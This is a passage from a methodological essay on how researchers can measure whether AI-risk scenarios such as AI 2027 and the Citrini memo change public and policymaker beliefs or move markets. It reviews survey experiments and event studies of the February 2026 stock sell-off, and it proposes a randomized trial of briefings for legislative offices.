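LEAP shows how useful an open question about reasons can be. In its ninth wave, panelists forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that those who expected an early restriction cited new European enforcement powers and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. People don't always know what changed their minds, so researchers should check such reasons against people's earlier answers.

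## Experiments that expose people to an AI risk argument

Randomly assigning who reads a text makes readers and non-readers similar on average at the start, so later differences in their beliefs can be attributed to the text. A survey might also find that people who have read *AI 2027* expect AGI sooner than others do, but those readers chose to read it and may have expected AGI sooner already.

### What random assignment fixes

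Take 1,000 invented congressional aides, 300 of whom follow AI closely. Of those 300, 80% worry about losing control of AI, against 20% of the other 700. A scenario then comes out that changes nobody's mind. If 200 of the close followers and 100 of the others choose to read it, 60% of readers will be worried but only 29% of non-readers. In general,

difference between readers and non-readers = average effect on readers + difference that would have existed anyway.

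Here the whole 31-point gap comes from the second term. If a researcher instead assigns each aide to a group by coin flip, each group gets about 150 close followers and 350 others, and 38% of both groups are worried, so the second term is zero apart from chance. Random assignment also balances traits nobody thought to measure, which statistical adjustment can't do.

The comparison holds only for the people in the study, the text they saw and the moment when they answered. Most experiments on AI risk have participants read something that many of them would never have opened, and these readers may react differently from people who seek it out. Participants usually answer within minutes, so a change of mind that fades within days looks the same as a lasting one. Most participants are also paid members of online panels, who may not respond as a Senate aide would.

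Researchers can partly solve the first of these problems by asking people which of several texts they would choose, assigning the texts at random anyway, and reporting the effect separately for people who would have chosen the scenario.

### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on AI risk arguments are the three that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They recruited 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

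Each participant in the main treatment groups saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias, and a third saw headlines about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

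Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The effects of the extinction headlines, compared with no headlines, were small:

| Rating | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
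| | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The only sign of distraction, the drop of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed the threshold after adjustment and did not recur in June.

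An increase of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale, which is a respectable effect for a few headlines, and it appeared twice. But the same headlines also raised the ratings for immediate harms by at least about half as much, so part of the effect may be a general rise in unease about AI. The control group read nothing, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of the extinction message from the effect of reading any news about AI.

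These experiments show that a brief argument can make people more concerned about catastrophe, but not that it changes their timelines, because no question was about when AGI would arrive. The likelihood question covered the next ten years, so a participant could give a higher answer because they thought a disaster was more probable or because they thought it would come sooner. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition and for AI governance, but their article's main text reports no effects on either. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their result leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention inside institutions.

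### Telling people a date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to testing beliefs about timelines. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults either to be told that experts expected job-threatening "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a control group that got no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's.

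*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news release from Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that the dates hardly changed these estimates. Only the group given the 2060 date became significantly more worried about losing work, perhaps because that forecast seemed more credible. However, a significant result in only one group does not show that the 2060 date had a larger effect than the 2026 date. Earlier dates also generally failed to raise support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

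This is the best experimental evidence against the idea that naming an early date is enough to make people expect AI sooner. It is weaker evidence about *AI 2027*, which gives a step-by-step path to its date because a bare number is easy to dismiss. Participants were also forecasting job losses in an ordinary economy, which someone could expect well before AGI or decades after it.

People accept some claims after one brief exposure. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) built a copy of a large German news site and randomly varied whether readers saw a true or a false story. After reading a true story that crime had fallen, 68.5% of people said it had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who read a false story that it had risen. The stories had roughly no effect on how safe people felt or whether they supported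 facial recognition in public places. Experiments on three other topics gave the same pattern.

An AGI forecast resembles a crime statistic in some ways and a political attitude in others. No official source can supply the correct answer, and Menon and Zhang's participants seem to have kept their expected dates much as the German readers kept their attitudes. If that is typical, people may learn from a scenario what its writers predict without coming to predict it themselves.

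### Stories and plain information

Lifland thought a scenario makes AI feel more pressing than an abstract argument does. *The As-If Machine* (2026) supports a similar claim about two other long-term risks, one involving satellites and the other cuts to science funding. Participants worked with an AI system to imagine living through the consequences. This made the risks feel 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer than reading an expert's vignette did, and 0.80 and 0.90 closer than writing about an unrelated topic did. By subtraction, the vignette made the risks feel about half a standard deviation closer than the unrelated writing did.

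The effect on attitudes was less reliable. One participant found a 14-month wait for cancer care "unrealistic", and others accepted the wait but did not believe that funding cuts had caused it. Readers of *AI 2027* can similarly find the race between OpenBrain and China vivid but reject the step from faster programming to superintelligence.

Stories can also change what people do. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) tested how about 6,000 people responded to information about the Inflation Reduction Act, a US climate law. Learning about the law strengthened their belief that government responds to citizens, but only by 0.07 standard deviations. A short film about fictional climate campaigners, loosely presented as the law's backstory, strengthened that belief by 0.5 standard deviations and raised donations to lobbying groups by 19%. But the film added an example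 of successful campaigning as well as a plot, so isolating the effect of the story would require a comparison text that makes the same claims without one.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event, without a control group, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

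Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two surveys Kestin and Soares could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges and the analysis used the midpoint of each, so the median's rise from 50% to 70% was a move of only one range.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
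|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

One more person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, moved up. In total, 29 people moved up, six moved down and 54 did not move. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split this favourable to Soares would occur about once in 17,000 events, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

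The lack of a control group matters less here than it would in a year-long study, because the audience is unlikely to have heard about a new model or hack during an hour in a lecture hall. But a control group that heard an equally long talk on another topic would have shown how much answers change when people are asked the same question twice in an evening.

Social pressure is a more serious concern. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may give the answer he hopes for, even in an anonymous poll, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Asking everyone again a month later, away from the speaker, would help more than adding a control talk on another subject. The control talk would not solve the problem, since its audience would feel no pressure to raise its estimates of AI risk.

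Drop-out could also have affected the result. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those did not complete the second. Some may have dropped out because they were unimpressed. For the average change among all 129 to be zero, those 40 would have had to lower their estimates by an average of about 14 points. That would be a large move in the opposite direction from most of the audience, so drop-out may have exaggerated the rise but probably doesn't account for all of it. This calculation leaves out the roughly 50 people who skipped the first survey, because their starting estimates are unknown.

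Self-selection limits who the result applies to. The attendees chose to go to an evening talk with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The change within each person is still informative, but it is weak evidence of how a staffer would respond to a briefing her boss sent her to.

The pattern by familiarity fits the idea that newcomers change their views more easily, which would help explain why seasoned forecasters showed little reaction to *AI 2027*. But respondents rated their familiarity only after the event. Those who found the talk eye-opening might have concluded that they had known only "a little" before, while those who found nothing new in it might have rated themselves more highly. This post-treatment bias would produce the same pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference. The ten self-described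 experts are also too few to show that experts move down.

Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. This does not invalidate the figures, and the paper is open about its limitations, but an independent team might have asked about familiarity first or followed up with participants later. The survey also didn't ask about dates, which Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict.

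### Extinction against nearer harms

A scenario might raise concern without making anyone act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about AI would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

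Respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly drawn messages, and picked the most and least compelling message in each. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose instead of rating everything highly. Messages about jobs ranked highest and those about children also scored well, while those about existential risk scored lowest overall.

The method scores messages only relative to each other, so it does not measure how much any message moves people. One that always loses to a message about children might still move many people who see it alone. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could lower the whole theme's score. A single line about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme, and weak wording could have done the same to extinction. No one in the study read a scenario. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027*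 feels unrealistic to the public because people underestimate exponential growth, but their message test does not examine this.

The paper is a campaign document as well as a study. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. The paper first presents the case for talking about jobs and children, then describes the test as validating it. But its authors also fear extinction and say that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had some reason to hope the extinction message would score better.

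The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because people can become more concerned about extinction after reading about it and still find job losses a better reason to write to Congress. This suggests that a scenario is more likely to influence politicians by reaching them directly than by causing voters to put pressure on them.

### Reports from tabletop exercises

The AI Futures Project reports on its fundraising page that it has run about 35 tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 players take roles such as the US president or the head of a leading AI company. Two people told the group that the exercise had caused them to change career path.

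These two career changes are weaker evidence than the Harvard survey, which at least recorded what everyone thought beforehand and counted those whose views didn't change. Changing career is a bigger step than ticking a box on a survey, and the two people may be right about the cause. But 35 games have room for 280 to 490 players, so two is less than 1%, and some people in any group that size would change direction within a few months. Those who spend four hours playing a game about AGI may already be thinking of working on it. Demand also spread by word of mouth from satisfied players, which would tend to bring in people who liked the idea. The group had a reason to mention the successes, since it was asking for donations.

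### Randomising real news

Experiments on individuals miss what happens when readers talk to one another or reporters follow up a story. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this limitation by randomising when articles appeared instead of who read them. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets and had groups of them publish articles on randomly chosen dates.

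For each trial, two to five outlets prepared articles on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly picked one for running the articles and used the other as the control. Because the whole country was in the treatment group one week and the control group the other, the comparison included people who never saw the articles but heard about them from someone else.

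After 35 such trials, the estimated effect was 13,166 extra Twitter posts on the policy area over the week, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's posts or about 10% of a week's. Each trial used only about three articles. Most of the effect came in the first few days, and by the sixth day it was close to zero.

This study shows that researchers can measure the media's effect on public discussion outside the laboratory, and that even a few articles can have a noticeable effect. It also gives a reason for caution about *AI 2027*, since any decent set of articles may produce a burst of discussion after publication. The researchers looked for pairs of similar weeks, which typically led them to periods they expected to be relatively quiet, whereas April 2025 was far from quiet. They also counted posts by the public rather than time spent by lawmakers.

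The AI Futures Project or 80,000 Hours could randomise the release dates of future work, though it is too late to do this for *AI 2027*. An organisation planning ten videos about AI scenarios could pick a pair of similar weeks for each video and toss a coin to decide which week to release it in. Researchers could then compare how often members of Congress posted about losing control of AI in the release week and the other week in each pair. The organisation would need to finish the videos well in advance and keep to the assigned weeks, even if an event such as a hack made an earlier release tempting.

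### A trial for a scenario

Experiments on working politicians are feasible. In late 2021, researchers and an AI think tank sent emails about AI policy to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the think tank. The subjects of the stories included competition with China and the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error, according to Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). The researchers measured engagement by whether recipients clicked a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, compared with the plain description. This is evidence that stories get legislators' attention about as well as expert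 information does, but not that they change beliefs.

Effects on decisions can appear long after exposure. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited Brazilian mayors to a convention session about research on reminder letters for taxpayers. Learning about the research made a mayor's town ten percentage points more likely to use the letters, and Columbia Business School gives the follow-up period as 15 to 24 months. However, reminder letters are cheap and a mayor can simply adopt them, while one legislative office can do little about superintelligence on its own.

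A trial of a scenario could combine these designs. Researchers would randomly divide legislative offices into three groups. Two groups would get the same invitation to a one-hour briefing on the future of AI, because a more exciting title for one briefing could attract different people. The third group would be invited only after the trial ended. One briefing would take staff through a scenario such as *AI 2027*. The other would have the same presenter, facts and dates but no plot, and would cover what AI can do, how fast it is improving and when forecasters expect AGI.

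Six months later, researchers would ask staff for their median date for AGI and how many hours they had spent on AI the previous week. Coders who did not know which group each office was in would also search its speeches, letters and bills for concerns about losing control of AI. Public records exist even for offices that ignore the survey, so drop-out would not affect this outcome.

| Comparison at six months | What it identifies |
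|---|---|
| Scenario briefing and capabilities briefing | The effect of telling the same forecasts as a story |
| Capabilities briefing and no briefing yet | The effect of being offered information about AI without a story |
| Scenario briefing and no briefing yet | The combined effect of being offered the story and the information |

The analysis should include every invited office, even those that sent nobody, because the offices that turn up select themselves. If 10% of uninvited offices raised loss of control within six months and 14% of those invited to the scenario briefing did, the effect of the invitation would be four points. If 40% of invited offices attended, the effect on those offices would be

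4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points,

provided that the invitation did nothing by itself and no uninvited office got in.

Low attendance means the trial needs a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 14%, it would need about 1,030 offices in each group, and Congress has only 535 voting members. If every invited office attended, the rise would be from 10% to 20%, and about 200 offices per group would be enough. Researchers could get close to that by recruiting only offices that had already agreed to attend, but three groups of 200 would still be more offices than Congress has. State legislatures together have enough offices, but a trial there would measure effects on state lawmakers, and the claim is about Washington.

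Another option is to brief the same people on several subjects. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes meeting about 75 legislators in a southern state and briefing each on four bills picked at random from 16. He could then compare a legislator's position on a bill with those of colleagues briefed on other bills. A group offering briefings on AI, pandemics and energy could randomize the subjects in the same way and get more information from each office.

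Staff talk to colleagues, so the trial should assign whole offices, not individuals. It could also measure how ideas spread between offices by inviting a quarter of the offices in some state legislatures and three quarters in others. If uninvited offices changed more in legislatures where more of the other offices had attended, the scenario would be having an effect that a simple comparison of invited and uninvited offices misses.

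Some staff would already have read *AI 2027* or heard its argument, which would shrink the difference between the groups, so researchers should record prior exposure before the briefings. The trial would measure the effect of one more hour with a scenario after years of AI news, not the effect of publication in April 2025. News during the six months would reach all three groups, so it would not bias the comparison. If another hack occurred, the trial could also test whether scenarios prepare people for such news.

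## Using the publication date as a test, and the 2026 stock market case

Each of the five main scenarios has an exact publication date, so a researcher can use an event study to treat that date as a rough experiment, even though nobody randomised the release. Economists mostly use this method on share prices. Citrini's memo about an AI-driven financial crisis is the obvious scenario to try it on, because US shares fell the day after it came out.

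### How an event study works

For a company's shares, the method has four steps:

1. Estimate how the shares normally behave, using a period that ends well before the event. The usual model is a straight line: expected return = α + β × market return. Here β measures how strongly the shares respond to the market, and α is their average return on a day when the market doesn't move.
2. Choose a window of days around the event, preferably before looking at the results. A short window lets in less unrelated news, but a long one catches slower reactions.
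3. Subtract the expected return from the actual return on each day and add up the differences. The total is the cumulative abnormal return:

   CAR = sum over the window of [actual return − (α + β × market return)].

4. Repeat the calculation on placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened, to see how often a change that large occurs anyway.

Suppose a scenario about payment companies comes out on a Sunday, and one such company has an α of zero and a β of 1.25.

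| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1.0% | −1.25% | −5.0% | −3.75 points |
| Tuesday | +0.8% | +1.0% | +0.4% | −0.6 points |
| Total | | | | −4.35 points |

If 8 of 99 placebo dates show a fall at least as large, the publication date ranks ninth out of 100, which is not very unusual. If none does, something unusual probably happened on those two days, but the calculation can't show what. To attribute the fall to the scenario, the researcher has to assume that no other news in the window affected the company. The method can also understate an effect, because a scenario that pulls down the whole market also pulls down the expected return.

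Many outcomes have no equivalent of a market index. For these, an interrupted time series extends the outcome's past trend and tests for a jump or a change of slope at the publication date. It assumes the trend would have continued and that nothing else interrupted it. A synthetic control uses a weighted average of comparison series instead of a trend. For example, a blend of 60% cybersecurity speeches and 40% biotechnology speeches might have closely tracked speeches about AI for two years before publication. This method assumes the blend would have kept tracking them and that the scenario did not affect the comparison series.

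### The sell-off of 23 February 2026

Citrini published its memo on Sunday 22 February. On Monday, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 1.0%, the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7% and the Nasdaq composite 1.1% (Choe 2026, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, Associated Press). The S&P 500 regained 0.8% on Tuesday (Rennison 2026, *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*). The S&P 500 therefore fell 1% over a one-day window, but only about a quarter of a percent over a two-day window.

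Shares of several companies named in the memo fell much further than the index. The figures below come from Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini’s AI Scenario?*, The Defiant's *Credit Card Stocks Fall After Citrini AI Report* and the financial data company Fintool (2026).

| Company named in the memo | Monday's fall | By Tuesday afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.7% or 7.9% | Little changed |
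| Capital One | About 8% | Up about 4% |
| Mastercard | 3.7% or 6.3% | Up about 0.5% |
| Visa | About 4.4% | Flat |
| DoorDash, KKR, Blackstone | At least 6% each | |
| Uber, Apollo | At least 4% each | |

Some commentators attributed most of the sell-off to the memo. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called it the "primary reason for the tsunami of selling", and Prof G Media wrote that it had erased $300 billion in market value, without explaining how much of that would have been lost anyway. Others were more careful. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the memo may have played a role in the Dow's fall. He added that tariffs and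 a possible attack on Iran had already put investors on edge, so on his account the memo's effect depended on the market already being nervous.

Choe did not mention the memo. He led his report with tariffs, then turned to companies that investors thought AI would undercut. Rennison reported that one Wall Street trading desk told clients that Monday's indiscriminate selling of technology companies resembled what it had seen for months. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, wrote that the memo had "seemingly sparked" the volatility, but also quoted the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong's view that the market was "looking for an excuse to fall".

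*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trading firm's rebuttal of the memo. The firm argues that higher productivity raises real incomes and does not destroy demand. This has little bearing on whether the memo moved the market, since a bad economic argument can still frighten investors.

### Selling before the memo

Fears about AI had been pushing down share prices for weeks. On 12 February, ten days before the memo, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, called it the index's second-worst day since Thanksgiving. So the index had fallen further on at least two trading days since late November than it did on the Monday after the memo. Using the about 57 trading days in that period as placebo dates, the memo's Monday ranks third out of 58 at best,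 which makes it a bad day for the index as a whole but not an extraordinary one.

Software stocks had already fallen much further before that Monday than they fell on the day. Fintool reports that shares in Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, fell 8% that Monday and were down 47% for the year to date, so they must have been down about 42% before anyone outside Citrini had read the memo. Westbrook (2026), in *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral*, described the memo as the latest in a series of gloomy essays about AI.

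The selling had also been moving from one industry to another. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), a note by a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, lists software, insurance brokers, wealth managers, real estate brokers and logistics companies among those hit earlier. On 23 February Sosnick added Visa, Mastercard, Capital One, JPMorgan and many other financial companies. If this list is right, investors began selling large card companies heavily only after the publication of the memo, which describes AI agents cutting those companies out of transactions. That is better evidence for the memo's influence than the fall in the index. Still, the selling had reached a new industry every few days and might have reached card companies that week anyway.

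### Other news that weekend and on the Monday

On Friday, the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and he announced a new 10% tariff, which he raised to 15% on Saturday. A second TheStreet Pro column, *More Than Citrini Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*, complained that the financial media spent most of Monday blaming tariffs, when fear of AI had done more of the damage.

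The pattern of gains and losses supports that columnist's view. Higher tariffs should hurt companies that import a lot, yet TheStreet Pro counted retailers and Apple among Monday's safe havens. According to Sosnick, the only sectors up at midday were utilities, energy, health care and consumer staples, which he regards as relatively resistant to AI. Software, payment and delivery companies, which import little, fell hard. Tariffs don't explain this pattern well, though they probably made investors more nervous.

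The pattern is much less useful for separating the memo's effect from that of Anthropic's product announcements, which also made investors fearful about AI at the time. IBM's shares fell 13.2%, their steepest daily drop since October 2000. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) linked the fall to a blog post that Monday in which Anthropic said its Claude Code tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that many banks and insurers still run on IBM machines. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, fell 9.8% after Anthropic released a tool that finds security flaws in code. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news service, noted that this was the cybersecurity industry's second bad trading day in a row. The industry's fall had therefore begun on the Friday, before the memo was out.

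Some of Monday's other large falls had nothing to do with AI. United Airlines fell 5.2% after airlines cancelled thousands of flights because of a snowstorm, and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk fell 16.4% after a disappointing trial. An estimate of how much market value was lost because of the memo would have to exclude these losses.

### Did named companies fall more than similar ones?

If the memo moved prices, the companies in it should have fallen more than similar companies that it left out. The card companies allow a more detailed test because the memo describes different outcomes for them. In its scenario, according to an article on the trading platform Webull, Mastercard's shares drop 9% after a bad earnings report in 2027 and Visa partly recovers, while American Express and Capital One fall more than 10%. Monday's falls came in the same order. The Defiant reported that American Express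 and Capital One lost about 8%, Mastercard 6.3% and Visa 4.4%.

This match is suggestive but uncertain. If Mastercard lost only 3.7%, as Fintool reports, it did better than Visa and the order no longer matches. Prof G Media's figure of at least 4% also conflicts with Fintool's. American Express and Capital One lend to their customers, while Visa and Mastercard mainly process payments, so any fear of a recession would tend to hurt the two lenders more.

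Citrini also chose businesses that looked vulnerable to AI, and these would probably fall more than others in any AI scare. Alap Shah, a co-author, confirmed that his hedge fund had bet against companies it expected AI to disrupt. A fairer test would compare the gap between named and unnamed companies on 23 February with the gap in earlier scares. In a hypothetical example, the named companies fall five points more than a matched group on 23 February, having fallen three points more on 12 February, after allowing for the size of each sell-off. Only the extra two points might then be due to the memo. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, although the prices are public and it would take an analyst perhaps a day.

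### Two causes in one window

A study of Anthropic's announcements happens to cover the memo's first trading day. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) examined how news about AI's ability to rewrite old code affected 31 companies. Eight were vendors, such as IBM and Accenture, that earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems. Sixteen were banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. The other seven were software and infrastructure companies, and Gong used their average return as the benchmark instead of the whole market's.

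Gong dated the event to Tuesday 24 February and used a main window that ran from one trading day before to one day after. Monday is therefore in the main window, but not in a shorter one that starts on Tuesday. Subtracting one from the other gives the abnormal return for Monday alone:

| Group | Monday to Wednesday | Tuesday and Wednesday | Monday, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | −6.39% | −0.92% | −5.47 points |
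| Financial companies | −2.61% | +0.26% | −2.87 points |

About 86% of the vendors' abnormal fall, and all of the financial companies', came on Monday. Gong treats the result as a response to news about what AI can do, and the study's reference list has no entry for Citrini. But someone studying the memo could have run the same calculation correctly and credited the memo with the whole fall.

Comparing the two groups offers some help in separating the causes. The COBOL post was an obvious trigger for IBM's 13.2% fall, which alone accounts for about 1.7 points of the eight vendors' average loss before any adjustment for the benchmark. The post is a weaker explanation for the financial companies' losses, since Gong reasons that cheaper modernisation could help companies that use old systems. The memo names two of the sixteen financial companies, American Express and Capital One. Anthropic therefore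 looks like the more likely cause of the vendors' losses, and Citrini the more likely cause of some of the financial companies' losses, though no figure in the study can confirm this.

The choice of benchmark adds to the uncertainty. Four of the seven benchmark companies, Intuit, Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow, lost between 4.6% and 8.0% on Monday, so an abnormal return measured against the benchmark leaves out much of any damage that the memo or Anthropic did to technology shares generally. The vendors' standard error of 1.4 points is probably also too small, because it seems to have been calculated as if the eight companies' returns were independent, although they all faced the same news on the same day. Placebo dates would help by showing how often the group's average moves six points in three days.

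Minute-by-minute prices might separate the two causes better. Sosnick was surprised that the market opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose, because overnight futures trading had reversed Friday's gains. The tariffs and the memo were both public before the market opened, while Anthropic's COBOL post came out only on Monday. But the memo could still have caused a fall later in the day, because it circulated on Wall Street throughout the day and Sosnick had never heard of Citrini until then. When a text spreads by word of mouth, the time when traders hear of it matters more than the time of publication, but is much harder to establish.

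### What model releases do to share prices

Averaging over many events can isolate the effect of one cause when a single event can't, as long as the other news differs each time. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied returns around 29 model releases by five leading AI developers and 36 by other companies. They first measured how closely each company's share price had moved with growth in AI use, based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. They then compared the fifth of companies whose share prices had the highest sensitivity to that growth with the fifth that had the lowest.

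From the day of a leading developer's release to five trading days later, the most sensitive companies outperformed by 1.7 percentage points. Adjusting for standard influences on returns, such as company size and recent momentum, cut this to 0.9 points, which was significant only at the 10% level. Because the adjustment nearly halved an average over 29 events, an estimate from one Monday deserves even less confidence.

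The gap had also begun to open before the releases. It grows to about 3.5 points when measured from five days before, so roughly half of it seems to have come early. Investors may have expected the releases or heard rumours, or AI shares may have been rising for other reasons. In each case, the official date comes too late to capture the full effect. A published scenario could have the same problem if drafts circulate beforehand, as they did for *AI 2027*. The Citrini memo seems to have come as more of a surprise.

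Borri and colleagues' measure of exposure can't simply be reused to test the memo, because a company can gain when AI use grows and its stock can still fall when people read a frightening story about AI. Among S&P 500 companies, the advertising software company AppLovin has the highest positive sensitivity to growth in AI use on this measure, and the travel site Expedia ranks near the top. Yet AppLovin lost 9.1% on 23 February and Expedia lost 7%, as investors sold companies they saw as AI's likely losers.

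*Markets in Focus*, published by the index company MSCI, found that both product launches and viral research notes had moved software shares in 2026 as though managers had issued profit warnings. The memo probably made some shares fall further that Monday, especially those of the card companies. The evidence doesn't show that the memo caused all of the day's losses, and it isn't enough to estimate the memo's contribution precisely.

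Even a clean result would be weak evidence about timeline beliefs. An investor may sell because the memo convinced her that mass layoffs will come by 2028, or because she thinks other investors will panic and wants to sell first. Both sales lower the price by the same amount. People could also respond to the memo without believing it. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, publicly rejected its unemployment forecast on the Tuesday and said he had not read it deeply.

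### From share prices to hearings

Markets suit event studies because prices can respond within minutes, investors lose money if they react late, and thousands of past trading days can serve as placebo dates. Members of Congress who read a scenario face no such pressure to act quickly. Committees choose subjects and witnesses weeks ahead, so a hearing held the week after publication almost certainly has another cause, and a law can take years. Detecting a real effect on Congress therefore requires a window that is months long, which will also include other possible causes, such as new model releases and scandals.

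Small counts make a scenario's effect even harder to detect. Suppose committees normally hold two hearings a month on advanced AI, at random times. Over three months, the expected number is six, but chance alone will produce ten or more about 8% of the time. The total would have to reach 11 to be unusual by the common 5% standard. A scenario would therefore have to nearly double the number of hearings before anyone could reliably notice, and do so in a quarter when nothing else drew attention to AI.

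Over a long window, the result depends on the trend that would have continued without the text. A dispute about *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about pregnant teenagers, shows how much this can matter. MTV first broadcast the series across the United States in June 2009, so no part of the country could serve as an untreated comparison. In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (2015), the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine compared areas where the show had more and fewer viewers. Because people who chose to watch might have differed from others in their plans for having children, Kearney and Levine used MTV's ratings in each area before the show began to predict its audience. They concluded that the show had reduced teenage births by 4.3%. They also found that Google searches and tweets about birth control and abortion increased, which gave the claim a plausible mechanism.

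David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner re-examined the data in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2020). The comparison works only if births in areas with many and few MTV viewers would have followed parallel trends without the show. But these areas also differed in unemployment and in racial and ethnic make-up, and teenage births were changing at different rates in different kinds of area. The effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for such trends. They also ran placebo tests on earlier years and found an "effect" long before MTV broadcast the show.

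Kearney and Levine had answered an earlier version of this critique in 2016. They saw no sign of diverging trends between 2005 and 2010, the years they had used. They argued that a false result in one earlier period did not undo the evidence of a break when the show began, and that their finding held under almost every alternative specification. Their defence of the statistics is reasonable, and the show may have had some effect. But if a method detects a programme's influence before the programme exists, its later estimates can't be trusted, at least without a good explanation of the false result.

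The same mistake would be easy to make with *AI 2027*. In this invented example, a researcher counts yearly statements about AI by members from technology-heavy districts, where more people probably read the scenario, and by other members:

| Average statements per member | Two years before | One year before | Year of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-heavy districts | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Other districts | 10 | 11 | 12 |

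Between the last two years, the first group rises by four statements per member and the second by one, so the gap between them grows by three. The gap had also grown by three the year before. If that trend would have continued without the scenario, the scenario added nothing. Data for only the last two years would not show the earlier growth, so the scenario would appear to have added three statements per member.

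### A design for *AI 2027*

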